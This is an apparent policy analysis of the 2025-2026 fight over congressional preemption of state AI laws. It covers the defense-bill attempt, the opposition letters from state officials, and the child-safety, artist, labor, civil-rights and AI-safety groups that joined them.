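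The defense bill appealed to supporters of the ban because Congress passes one every year and members often attach unrelated measures to it. The Byrd Rule also does not apply to it, so nobody had to present the ban as a matter of broadband spending. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, as ordinary bills do, so in November Republicans needed at least seven Democrats, plus one more for each Republican who refused to support the ban. In July, they could have passed a moratorium without any Democrats if they had stayed united.

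Democrats made clear they would use that leverage. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a member of the Commerce Committee, called the proposal a "poison pill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Republican enthusiasm was uneven. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition that opposed the plan, said neither Thune nor Johnson had done much to promote it. Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, led a late push to include it, according to Fisher Phillips.

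Trump had asked for a federal standard, but the proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without setting any new federal rules, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*. Critics had attacked the same defect in the summer. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blames the defeat on this opening position. It argues that Scalise and Cruz were probably willing to negotiate, but that starting with a bare override united child-safety groups, AI-safety advocates, the left and Trump's populist allies against them. It also describes a shift near the end, when Nathan Leamer, who runs a group financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed a framework that the industry would have considered too expansive six months before.

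On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision and that leaders were "still looking at other places," according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Hawley welcomed the news and wrote that the provision "should remain OUT."

As far as the public record shows, no single member kept the clause blocking state AI laws out of the defense bill. Negotiators from the House and Senate Armed Services Committees settle the final text in private before each chamber votes on the whole bill, so they can drop a clause without anyone having to vote against it. Most plausibly, several groups each had enough power to stop the clause. Senate Democrats could withhold votes the bill needed. Republican opponents made it harder for leaders to claim that only Democrats stood in the way, and the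 negotiators had little reason to endanger military pay and weapons programs over a dispute about state technology laws.

This episode shows less than the others about individual members, because none of them had to take a position. It does suggest that the leaders doubted they had the votes. Scalise dropped the provision two weeks after Trump's post, and a party leader who expects to win seldom drops something the president has publicly demanded.

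## Why did governors, attorneys general and state legislators object?

Governors, attorneys general and state legislators objected mainly because preemption would have stopped them from enforcing AI laws they already had, while Congress offered little or nothing to replace those laws. They also had an interest in keeping their own powers. Republican officials had a reason to keep quiet, because their party's leaders in Washington wanted preemption and President Trump publicly demanded it from November 2025. Their signatures on joint letters are therefore stronger evidence of real opposition than the Democrats' signatures are.

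In May 2025, forty attorneys general, who enforce state law, asked Congress to reject the moratorium, according to the office of the Tennessee Attorney General, who led the letter with colleagues from Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont. On June 3, 260 legislators from all 50 states made the same request, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, a release from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Seventeen Republican governors (2025) followed on June 27.

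When House leaders turned to the defense bill to preempt state AI laws in November, legislators and attorneys general wrote again. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reports more than 290 legislators, but its party figures add up to 280. The National Association of Attorneys General lists 36 signers of the attorneys general's letter. In March 2026, 51 Republican legislators wrote to Trump in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). That June, 203 legislators opposed the preemption clause in the draft Great American AI Act, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

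| Date | Signers | Organizer | What they opposed | What they asked for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 40 attorneys general: 22 Democrats and 15 Republicans from the states, plus DC and two territories | Attorneys general of Tennessee, Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont | Ten-year moratorium in the reconciliation bill | Reject it | Tennessee Attorney General |
| June 3, 2025 | 260 legislators: 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats, 1 independent | ARI and four allied groups | The same moratorium | Drop it | MacKenzie |
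| June 27, 2025 | 17 governors, all Republicans | Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas | The same moratorium | Strip it from the bill | Republican governors |
| November 24, 2025 | 280 legislators: 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans, 1 independent | ARI published it | Preemption in the defense bill | Keep it out | MacKenzie |
| November 25, 2025 | 36 attorneys general: 21 Democrats and 11 Republicans from the states, plus DC and three territories | Attorneys general of North Carolina, Utah, New Hampshire and New York | Moratorium in the defense bill | Reject it and work with states on federal rules | National Association of Attorneys General |
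| March 3, 2026 | 51 legislators, all Republicans | ARI | White House pressure against state AI bills | Stop the pressure and treat states as partners | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| June 16, 2026 | 203 legislators: 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans, 1 independent | ARI, with one state senator from each party | Three-year preemption in the Great American AI Act draft | Reject it | Senator Michael Moore |

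### Laws the states already had

Governors, attorneys general and state legislators all pointed to laws already in force. The Republican governors cited Arkansas, which had written copyright guidelines for generative AI, protected people from unauthorized use of their likeness and banned sexually explicit AI images of real people. They also cited Utah's disclosure law. The attorneys general listed state laws against deepfakes, deception of voters, spam calls and rent-setting by algorithm. Twenty states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, and most of those laws let residents opt out of high-risk automated decisions.

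Bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material were the most powerful of these examples. NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, told Congress that 45 states had made such material a crime. But these bans were probably the least at risk, because the House's exemption for criminal laws would probably have let prosecutors keep enforcing them.

Other laws against sexual deepfakes were less secure. Michigan's law makes nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images a crime and lets victims sue, as Matthew Bierlein, a Republican legislator there, described in Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts*. Under the House exemption, a court might have left the criminal ban in force but suspended the victims' right to sue.

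The moratorium would have most affected civil laws that single out AI or automated decisions. Laws on rent-setting software are a clear example, because a program that tells landlords what to charge fits the House's broad definition of an automated decision system. Utah's disclosure law and Arkansas's copyright guidelines would also have been at risk because they apply only to AI. The officials were right that working laws would lapse, but some of the laws they mentioned most often would have survived.

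### Harms that move faster than Congress

The attorneys general also argued that they needed new laws. In November 2025 they described convincing scams aimed at grandparents and chatbots that deepened users' delusions, held inappropriate conversations with children and encouraged suicidal thoughts, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025).

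The attorneys general enforce the general consumer-protection laws that supporters of the moratorium relied on, and they thought those laws insufficient. *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* (Terrell, 2025) summarizes their letter, which sought "narrowly tailored" statutes to "complement longstanding" bans on unfair and deceptive practices. A general law is easier to use against a company that lies about its chatbot than against one that made no promises about how its chatbot talks to a 13-year-old.

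Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general and a leader of the May 2025 letter, worried most about enforcement. In Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), he called the prospect of locking out "anybody with enforcement authority and the will to use it" for ten years "genuinely scary." He was more optimistic about the framework the White House released in March 2026, though he still worried about Trump's closeness to the AI industry. So at least one leading opponent of the moratorium did not rule out every federal override.

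Legislators put more weight on the length of the ban. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House who had worked at Google for five years, called a decade "a lifetime in technology," according to Pluribus News. Brandon Guffey, the South Carolina Republican who led the June 2025 letter with Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, said that two years earlier nobody would have expected an AI chatbot to coach children to take their own lives. His example supports their argument, because if Congress had frozen state law in 2023, legislators would have had no way to respond to a danger that few of them had yet heard of.

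### Congress's record on privacy and social media

State officials also doubted that Congress would ever regulate AI itself. The Republican governors complained that their citizens would have to wait for "some as-yet-unwritten regulations." Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, said Congress could not "fail to create real safeguards and then block the states." Their best evidence was privacy, where Congress had passed no equivalent of the states' comprehensive laws.

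The legislators who signed in June 2026 drew on their experience with social media. They wrote that letting Silicon Valley "write its own rulebook" had left families exposed, and that they had spent years dealing with the results (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The comparison is persuasive on one point, which is that a moratorium would have removed the pressure from state laws that has usually led industries to accept federal rules.

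The state lawmakers wrote that the Great American AI Act draft would override state laws on AI development "without implementing a federal framework," but the draft did contain federal rules for frontier developers. It also left states free to pass generally applicable laws and to regulate models after deployment, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. A fairer complaint would have been that the draft suspended more kinds of state law than it replaced.

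Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, disputed the claim that state rules drive companies away. In a separate letter on November 21, 2025, he noted that California had a pioneering privacy law and was still home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies (California Attorney General, 2025). This is decent evidence that privacy rules do not deter AI investment, but it shows little about the effect of AI rules, because the companies had settled in California long before the state regulated them and SB 53 was only two months old.

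### States' rights, broadband money and must-pass bills

Republican officials made the constitutional argument more often than Democrats did. By presenting preemption as a breach of federalism, they could oppose Trump's policy while claiming to be the more consistent conservatives. In March 2026, 51 Republican legislators wrote to him that they "strongly support" his commitment to American leadership in AI, and that freezing state policy would undermine a principle "that conservatives have long defended." They offered to help "promote consistency and clarity where appropriate."

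The immediate cause of that letter was a one-line memorandum of February 15, in which the White House told Utah lawmakers it opposed a Republican's bill on large AI developers, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The signers were also thinking of Florida, where the White House was working against an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis.

Local governments were particularly worried about broadband money. On June 26, 2025, six associations of states, counties, cities and their officials wrote to congressional leaders that tying federal funds to the moratorium would punish rural and underserved places that rely on those funds for telemedicine, distance learning and precision farming (NASCIO et al., 2025). They also went further than the governors and attorneys general by urging Congress to oppose "any future attempts" to preempt state and local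 AI policy, not just this moratorium. The associations' six chief executives signed the letter. Their job is to defend their members' powers, so the letter reflects a standing institutional position more than a considered view of AI.

The 17 Republican governors wrote that the provision would "strip the right of any state to regulate this technology in any way." They did not mention broadband, although the Senate had by then made the ban a condition on broadband grants. Their description roughly fit the House's ban but overstated the Senate's. Still, the unsettled dispute over the money gave them some reason to fear that the Senate's version would have the same effect.

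They had a better case on procedure. They accused Congress of "burying a provision" in a large bill "without a thoughtful public debate," and Representative Greene's admission that she had missed the moratorium supported this complaint. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* reports that in November the attorneys general asked Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defense bill.

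The Great American AI Act's sponsors, one from each party, published it as a draft, invited debate and did not attach it to a bill Congress had to pass. More than 200 legislators still opposed its preemption clause, so a fair hearing was not enough to win over that group, at least.

### Who organized the letters and who did not sign

ARI, an advocacy group, organized most of the legislators' letters. It ran the June 2025 effort with Mothers Against Media Addiction, Encode, Common Sense and the Transparency Coalition, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. It also organized the March 2026 letter, as MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026) reports, and helped write the June 2026 letter. Legislators who sign such letters agree with the position but seldom choose the words, so the similar arguments and the repeated phrase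 "laboratories of democracy" are not evidence that hundreds of people reached the same view separately.

ARI did not oppose all preemption. Its president, Brad Carson, said in June 2025 that there was "room for a debate" on overriding a targeted set of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework. The letters' demands for outright rejection were partly a campaign tactic against particular bills.

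State officials also objected outside ARI's letters. In June 2025 two Republicans in the Wisconsin Assembly, Dan Knodl and Shannon Zimmerman, led 33 of the state's legislators from both parties in a letter to Congress, according to WisPolitics' *Wisconsin lawmakers oppose federal ban on state AI legislation*. A bipartisan group in the California Legislature (2025) had sent a letter in May. Objections also came from the Republican mainstream. The governors' letter came from Sanders, who had been Trump's press secretary, and the Republican Governors Association, the party's campaign organization for governors, publicized it.

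Ten of the 27 Republican governors did not sign the June letter, including those of Texas, Florida, Ohio, Virginia and Indiana. Thirteen attorneys general, all Republicans, did not sign the May letter, but nine of their states, among them Georgia, Missouri and Iowa, had a governor who signed in June. In 46 states, the governor or the attorney general opposed the moratorium in writing within about six weeks. The exceptions were Texas, Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia.

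Governors who did not sign Sanders's letter did not necessarily support preemption. DeSantis did not sign, and he became one of preemption's best-known Republican critics. Greg Abbott of Texas did not sign either, although he had just approved his state's own AI act. Kentucky's governor is a Democrat, and Sanders had collected signatures only from Republicans. In Colorado, Governor Polis wanted a shorter moratorium, while the attorney general, a fellow Democrat, helped lead the attorneys general's letter against it.

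Between June and November 2025, the number of Republican legislators who signed letters against blocking state AI laws fell from 130 to 103, and the number of Republican state attorneys general fell from 15 to 11. The attorneys general of Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia did not sign again, and Idaho's joined. The November letters came within a week of Trump's demand for a single federal standard.

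Organizers also had much less time in November, which might explain some of the drop. But Democratic legislators' signatures rose from 129 to 176 under the same time pressure, and only one Democratic attorney general, Colorado's, left the list. Trump's demand probably reduced the number of Republican signers, though most Republican attorneys general who had signed in May signed again.

### The 51 who signed twice

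Of the 203 legislators who signed in June 2026, 51 had also signed the June 2025 letter, according to StateScoop. (The March 2026 letter also had 51 signers, but they are a different group.) About three quarters of the June 2026 signers were new, and about four fifths of the 2025 signers did not sign again. Turnover in office explains little of this, because only Virginia and New Jersey held regular legislative elections between June 2025 and June 2026.

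Many of the 209 who did not sign again may have changed their minds or found the newer proposal acceptable, as it was milder, covering only AI development and lasting three years instead of ten. Alternatively, signing may depend largely on who opens an advocacy group's email in a given week.

In March 2026, 51 Republicans wrote to Trump asking him to stop blocking state AI laws. Only 19 of them signed a June letter asking Congress not to override those laws. A few of the other 32 may have resented White House pressure more than an open debate in Congress. Most are unlikely to have started supporting preemption within three months, so chance and inattention probably account for much of the difference.

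If that is right, the small overlap means that opposition was wider than either June letter alone shows, since 412 different legislators signed at least one of them. It also means that the committed core was small. The 412 signers are about 6 percent of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, and the 51 who signed both letters are less than 1 percent. The letters don't show what the other legislators thought.

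The names on the later list are also spread unevenly across the country. Vermont, one of the smallest states, supplied 28 of the 203 names in June 2026, and California supplied one. Texas and Florida supplied none in either March or June. Republican opposition did have a base in Ohio, a large state whose governor had not signed in 2025. Thirteen of the 51 Republicans who wrote to Trump were from Ohio, including Senator Louis Blessing, who helped lead the June letter.

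### What the governors accepted in November 2026

The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, did not sign the joint letters of 2025. Polis, its chair until that July, supported a pause. When the White House published its framework for Congress in March 2026, the association's staff described it in *In Summary* without endorsing or opposing it.

That changed in the autumn. On October 1, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat and the new chair, announced that he was forming a bipartisan group on AI and said governors "cannot just sit on our hands" while Washington did nothing, according to Sloan (2026), *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. Mike Braun of Indiana, the Republican vice chair, joined him, as did Josh Stein of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Spencer Cox of Utah, a Republican.

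On November 22 the National Governors Association published the principles of the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance in *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). The principles are meant partly to guide the incoming Congress. The council's name uses Trump's vocabulary, but only one of its four leaders, Cox, had signed the Republican governors' letter of 2025.

Under the governors' principles, the federal government would handle national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI, and states would protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use it, according to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Moore said workers, consumers and children most need protection. The governors also want help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, evidence-based safeguards that are reviewed regularly, and federal and state rules that neither conflict nor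 favor large companies over small ones. Developers of advanced models would undergo independent safety reviews and report serious incidents.

On paper this is close to the White House framework, which also holds that states should not regulate AI development. But the governors would leave the use of AI to the states, while the White House asked Congress to stop states from unduly burdening lawful uses. The White House would still keep state laws of general applicability that protect children and consumers. Under the governors' division, a state would keep the invented law that requires hourly reminders and parental consent when children use chatbots. Under the White House's, the company could argue that a law written only for AI is not generally applicable. The governors also asked for more federal oversight than the White House did, since its framework relies on existing regulators and industry-led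 standards.

The principles don't settle the hardest question, which is whether a federal duty to manage the risks of powerful models would be a floor or a ceiling. A floor would let California keep SB 53 if Congress passed something weaker, while a ceiling would end it. The four governors urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws but stopped short of telling it not to.

State legislators had been less flexible. In June, 203 of them had rejected a three-year limit on state laws about AI development, the subject on which the governors were now inviting federal leadership. Their different jobs may partly explain this. A legislature that cannot write AI laws loses its main tool, while a governor still runs the agencies and must answer to voters if a dangerous model causes a disaster that no state could have prevented alone.

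## Why did child-safety groups, artists, unions and civil-rights groups join?

These groups joined because each relied on a different kind of state law, and the preemption proposals of 2025 offered no federal replacement for any of those laws. Child-safety groups wanted states to regulate chatbots that befriend minors. Musicians wanted to keep laws against cloned voices, while unions and civil-rights groups wanted rules for software that helps decide who gets a job, an apartment or a public benefit. AI safety groups wanted rules for frontier developers. In November 2025 more than 250 organizations signed a letter opposing preemption in the defense bill, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025).

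Supporters responded mainly by offering to exempt state child-safety laws. This addressed the objection the two parties shared most widely, but the exemption was hard to word and gave the other groups almost nothing.

### Parents, chatbots and lawsuits

On May 21, 2025, before the House had voted, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films and apps for parents, together with Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance, led 77 organizations in a letter against the moratorium (Common Sense Media, 2025). By mid-June, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition that Common Sense Media ran with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others (Common Sense Media, *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, 2025).

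Many of the laws these groups hoped to protect had not yet passed. Senator Cantwell's staff listed several in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. A New York bill would have made chatbot companies provide suicide-hotline information when self-harm came up. A Minnesota bill would have kept minors from using companion chatbots for recreation. A North Carolina bill would have given chatbot platforms a "duty of loyalty" to their users. All three would have applied only to chatbots, so the moratorium would have blocked them.

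The groups had less to lose on sexual deepfakes, because the House text exempted state criminal laws. Congress had also just passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

The campaigners included bereaved parents, many of whom had first campaigned over social media. In February 2026 the Alexander Neville, Becca Schmill and Devin J. Norring foundations, all named for young people whose families blame social media for their deaths, signed a letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Parents with similar complaints about AI followed. According to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, lost her daughter Juliana, who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

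Some parents went to court. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She accused the company of defective design, negligence and deceptive trade practices, all under state law. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed on May 21, 2025, the day before the House passed the moratorium. Her suit did not depend on a state AI law, which matters for the wording of any exemption.

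### Musicians and Senator Blackburn

Musicians feared losing state laws against imitation of their voices. Federal copyright protects a particular recording, so someone who uses AI to make a new song in a singer's voice may not infringe it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act fills that gap. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, also credits California and Illinois with protecting creators from unauthorized deepfakes. The day after the House vote, the Human Artistry Campaign (2025), a coalition of more than 180 organizations, wrote to the Senate to oppose "wiping dozens of state laws off the books."

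The musicians had a powerful ally in Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose constituents include Nashville's music industry. She chaired the Senate subcommittee that held a hearing on voice cloning on May 21, 2025. The country singer Martina McBride testified there that each of her recordings contains a piece of her that is "individual and unique" (McBride, 2025, *Statement of Martina McBride*). The hearing concerned Blackburn's NO FAKES Act, which would make people and companies liable for distributing unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or face.

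At that hearing Blackburn said Congress could not call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive," according to Tech Policy Press. She returned to this condition over the next year. She did not object to Congress overriding the ELVIS Act, as long as it first passed a national law to do the same job.

Her five-year compromise with Cruz in late June departed from that condition, apparently because she believed the listed exemptions would protect Tennessee's law. She gave up the compromise within about a day, after the people she had been negotiating for had rejected it. Songwriters of North America objected, and Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the text "without our input," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

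Blackburn conceded the point, telling Axios (2025) that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She now wanted Congress to pass a children's safety law and a privacy law before it blocked state AI laws. She also had a political reason to listen to Nashville, since she announced a campaign for governor of Tennessee that August. Susan Collins of Maine joined her in sponsoring the amendment to strip the moratorium. With Hawley also opposed, Cruz had no more Republican votes to lose.

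Support for artists did not by itself turn a senator against the moratorium. Thom Tillis co-sponsored the NO FAKES Act with Blackburn but cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

A year later, in June 2026, she was working with the White House and leading talks on a package that would block state AI regulation for three years in exchange for three federal measures: the NO FAKES Act, age verification and the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms, which were close to what she had demanded in 2025.

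### Unions and automated management

Unions worried about software that hires, schedules, monitors and fires people. In June 2025 the AFL-CIO (2025), the country's largest labor federation, and 32 other labor organizations wrote to the Senate with examples from their workplaces. They described secret algorithms that set nurses' schedules and assigned their patients, employers that monitored warehouse workers in bathrooms, and hiring programs that could shut out people by race or gender. Unions representing actors, writers and NFL players also signed, and the group objected to companies using creative workers' likenesses without permission.

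The Economic Policy Institute's *How banning state regulation of AI harms workers* (2025) also describes algorithms that work out the lowest wage a particular worker will accept for a particular task. It quotes a school bus driver who said managers used cameras installed for children's safety to listen to drivers and read their text messages.

Unions had fewer state laws to defend than musicians did. California's legislature passed a bill to stop employers from letting AI fire workers without human oversight, but Governor Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it, according to the Maritime Trades Department's *Federation*. Unions were mostly protecting their chance to win such laws later, and their best hope was in the states because Republicans controlled Congress and the White House.

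The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, cared most about driverless vehicles. Their president, Sean O'Brien, had spoken at the 2024 Republican convention, which made him a useful messenger to Republicans. He wrote to Congress on June 25, 2025, that the ban "denies citizens the ability to make choices at the local or state level," according to *Teamsters president urges Congress to scrap AI state law ban* (Godoy, 2025). The Teamsters' *Stop the Big Tech Power Grab* later credited the union with getting the ban removed. That probably overstates the union's role, since Blackburn did not mention workers when she explained her decision.

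Job losses were the weakest part of labor's case. In a December 2025 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), the American Federation of Teachers, a transport union and a California labor group warned of layoffs, citing hundreds of dockworkers' jobs lost to automation. But few state AI laws would stop a company from replacing workers with machines. The exceptions are rules that require a human driver or operator, which the transport unions wanted to keep.

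### Civil-rights groups and discrimination

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organizations, saw automated decisions as a new way to discriminate. More than 50 groups joined its June 2025 letter to the Senate, *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban*. The letter cited tenant-screening software that had wrongly advised landlords to reject qualified Black and Latino renters, and programs that had cut people with disabilities off from benefits.

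Civil-rights groups relied on Colorado's 2024 AI Act and on laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require accuracy standards or independent testing for facial recognition. Six of the seven people known at the time to have been misidentified by such systems were Black. On June 30 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) told senators it would include the moratorium vote in its ratings of them. That threat probably had little effect on Republicans, few of whom seek a high rating from the group.

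Supporters of preemption answered that discrimination is already illegal, but the groups replied that this protection was shrinking. Under the disparate impact rule, people can challenge a practice that disadvantages a protected group without proving intent. The Trump administration was trying to end that rule, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026). Without it, a rejected tenant would have to prove that a software company meant to discriminate, which is nearly impossible.

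For civil-rights groups, preemption was a direct attack. Trump's December 2025 order specifically targeted state laws on algorithmic discrimination, as the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and seven allied organizations pointed out. Civil-rights groups therefore could not hope, as musicians and parents could, that preemption's supporters had included their laws by accident.

### The AI safety groups

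Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organized both advocacy groups and state legislators. It helped bring together more than 130 groups against the 2025 moratorium and collect over 25,000 petition signatures, according to MacKenzie in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. AI safety groups like ARI and Encode cared especially about rules for frontier developers, but no state had such a law in force in June 2025. California's SB 53 was still a bill, and New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act.

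Their public case was largely about laws that mattered to other groups. When House leaders turned to the defense bill, ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, warned of the danger to young people, artists and workers, and did not mention catastrophic risk. The argument was accurate, because the proposals did threaten those laws, though supporters of preemption could fairly call it borrowed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also looked for partners on the right. In 2026 it and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, led 28 organizations in a letter to the Senate. The groups compared preemption to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post, and warned that repeating that approach for AI would leave families with little recourse, according to ARI.

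### Why child safety reached both parties

Protecting children from a company's product fits a Democratic case for consumer protection and a Republican case for parents' authority equally well. The other causes each required one party to accept something it disputed. Rules against algorithmic bias rest on ideas about discrimination that the Trump administration rejects, and limits on automated management favor employees over employers.

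State lawmakers retreated from broad bills on AI bias after governors vetoed or derailed them, then returned with narrower ones, including rules on how chatbots treat children, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). The U.S. Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in 2024 as part of a larger bill. The House passed a bipartisan package on children's online safety in the summer of 2026, according to *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Miller, 2026). Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor, canceled a committee session on AI before that August's recess and said he wanted to focus on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

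Conservative family groups also had state laws at stake. In a December 2025 letter published by the Institute for Family Studies (2025), a coalition of child-safety advocates told Trump that it had driven "dozens of state laws" to make the internet safer for children. Greenpeace USA, the NAACP and the Center for Arizona Policy, a Christian conservative group, would be unlikely to sign a common letter about climate or policing, but all three signed the June 2025 letter against the Blackburn-Cruz compromise.

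The coalition's members agreed that states should be free to protect children, but they agreed less on how to do it. Free-speech groups objected to the age checks in the package Blackburn was negotiating, and some of the organizations that fought the moratorium also oppose the Kids Online Safety Act.

### Why a child-safety exemption is hard to write

Much of the law that protects children does not mention them, so exempting child-safety laws might not preserve it. Garcia, for example, made claims under product-liability law, which protects anyone a defective product injures, and Florida's law on deceptive practices, which protects any consumer. If Congress overrode all state law as it applies to AI "except laws on child safety," a state could still require chatbots to remind minors that they are not human, but a company could argue that a lawsuit like Garcia's over her son's death was not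 based on a child-safety law.

Much depends on what the rest of the bill overrides. The 2025 House text left in place laws that treat AI like comparable technology, so Garcia's claims would probably have survived it. Under a bill without that protection, she would have only the exemption to rely on. A judge might also read a short list of exemptions as a sign that Congress meant to override everything not on the list.

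The Blackburn-Cruz compromise was meant to avoid this by exempting generally applicable laws and naming child online safety as an example. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the exemption, arguing that consumer-protection law, civil-rights law and court-made remedies were already safe and that the senators had only added some specific mentions.

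After its list of examples, the text included "a body of common law" (rules that judges have developed, such as negligence) and then required that the law address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." Readers disagreed about how much of the sentence that requirement covered. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought it most likely covered the whole list, so the ELVIS Act and laws on child sexual abuse material would have to pass the test and might well fail it. But they doubted that something as general as negligence law would burden AI disproportionately.

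The AFL-CIO was more worried about negligence and fraud claims, with some reason. "Disproportionate" implies a comparison with other products, but "undue" does not, and a company facing a large jury verdict could call it undue. Neither reading fully protected parents, because lawsuits like Garcia's faced the test either way. Child-safety statutes were secure only if the phrase covered common law alone.

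Even with a well-worded exemption for general laws, state officials may be unable to enforce those laws against AI companies. More than 250 organizations argued in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) that without AI-specific transparency rules, officials often could not learn enough about a system to do so. A parent suing an AI company has the same problem, at least until a court orders the company to hand over its records.

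A safer clause would preserve every state statute and common-law claim to the extent that it protects people under 18. It would explicitly name product liability, negligence and consumer fraud, and impose no burden test. But supporters of preemption have good reason to resist such a clause. Children use the same general-purpose chatbots as adults, so a state could justify almost any AI rule as protecting them, which would bring back the patchwork of state laws that the bill is meant to prevent. A narrower exemption would avoid this but leave parents without enough protection for their children.

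Trump's December 2025 order told his advisers to exempt child-safety laws from the preemption bill they were to draft, but it did not stop the Justice Department from suing over those laws in the meantime. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference, called such exemptions "hollow carveouts."

### Whom an exemption would satisfy

| Group | State laws it most wants to keep | Would a well-written child-safety exemption be enough? |
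|---|---|---|
| Child-safety and parents' groups | Chatbot rules, product liability, consumer protection | For many, though some also want a federal floor |
| Musicians | Voice and likeness laws | No, unless it also covered voices or Congress passed the NO FAKES Act |
| Unions | Rules on hiring, firing, monitoring and driverless vehicles | No |
| Civil-rights groups | Bias testing, facial-recognition standards | No |
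| AI safety groups | Safety duties for frontier developers | No |

Common Sense Media is the hardest of these groups to classify. Its founder, Jim Steyer, rejected the White House's March 2026 framework even though it kept general laws protecting children, and he said the federal government could "set the floor" (Common Sense Media, *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI*, 2026). The previous December, he had argued that seatbelt requirements and smoking bans began in the states (Common Sense Media, *Comment on Executive Order, "Ensuring A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"*, 2025). An exemption for child-safety laws answers part of that argument, provided it also covers laws that states have yet to write.

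Musicians would be the easiest to win over with a separate deal. The letter that McAnally signed for Songwriters of North America asked that states keep the right to act "until robust, enforceable federal protections are enacted," which implies that a strong federal law might be enough. But a law protecting voices would not settle everything, because California also requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data, which matters to artists who suspect that companies have used their work.

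Civil-rights groups told the Senate in 2025 that the moratorium "cannot be saved through edits," and in a July 2026 letter they asked House Democrats to exclude any preemption language from AI legislation. The AFL-CIO and ARI also signed that letter. ARI's president had taken a softer line a year earlier, when he said there was room to debate a targeted override paired with federal rules.

In November 2025 Republican leaders were considering pairing preemption with federal rules on children's online safety, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*. Unions and civil-rights groups had reason to fear strong child-safety rules more than weak ones, because if the bill had satisfied parents, they would have lost the allies whom Republicans found hardest to refuse.

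## Why did populist conservatives break with the White House?

Populist conservatives broke with the White House because they saw American AI companies as a danger and trusted state governments more than Washington to restrain them. President Trump and his technology advisers wanted preemption to shield those companies from state rules that they thought might let China catch up.

Populist conservatives had four complaints: that preemption violated states' rights, that it rewarded technology companies they distrusted, that it left children and families unprotected, and that AI would destroy jobs. A federal law that put binding, enforceable duties on AI companies in exchange for overriding state AI laws would address some of these complaints but not others.

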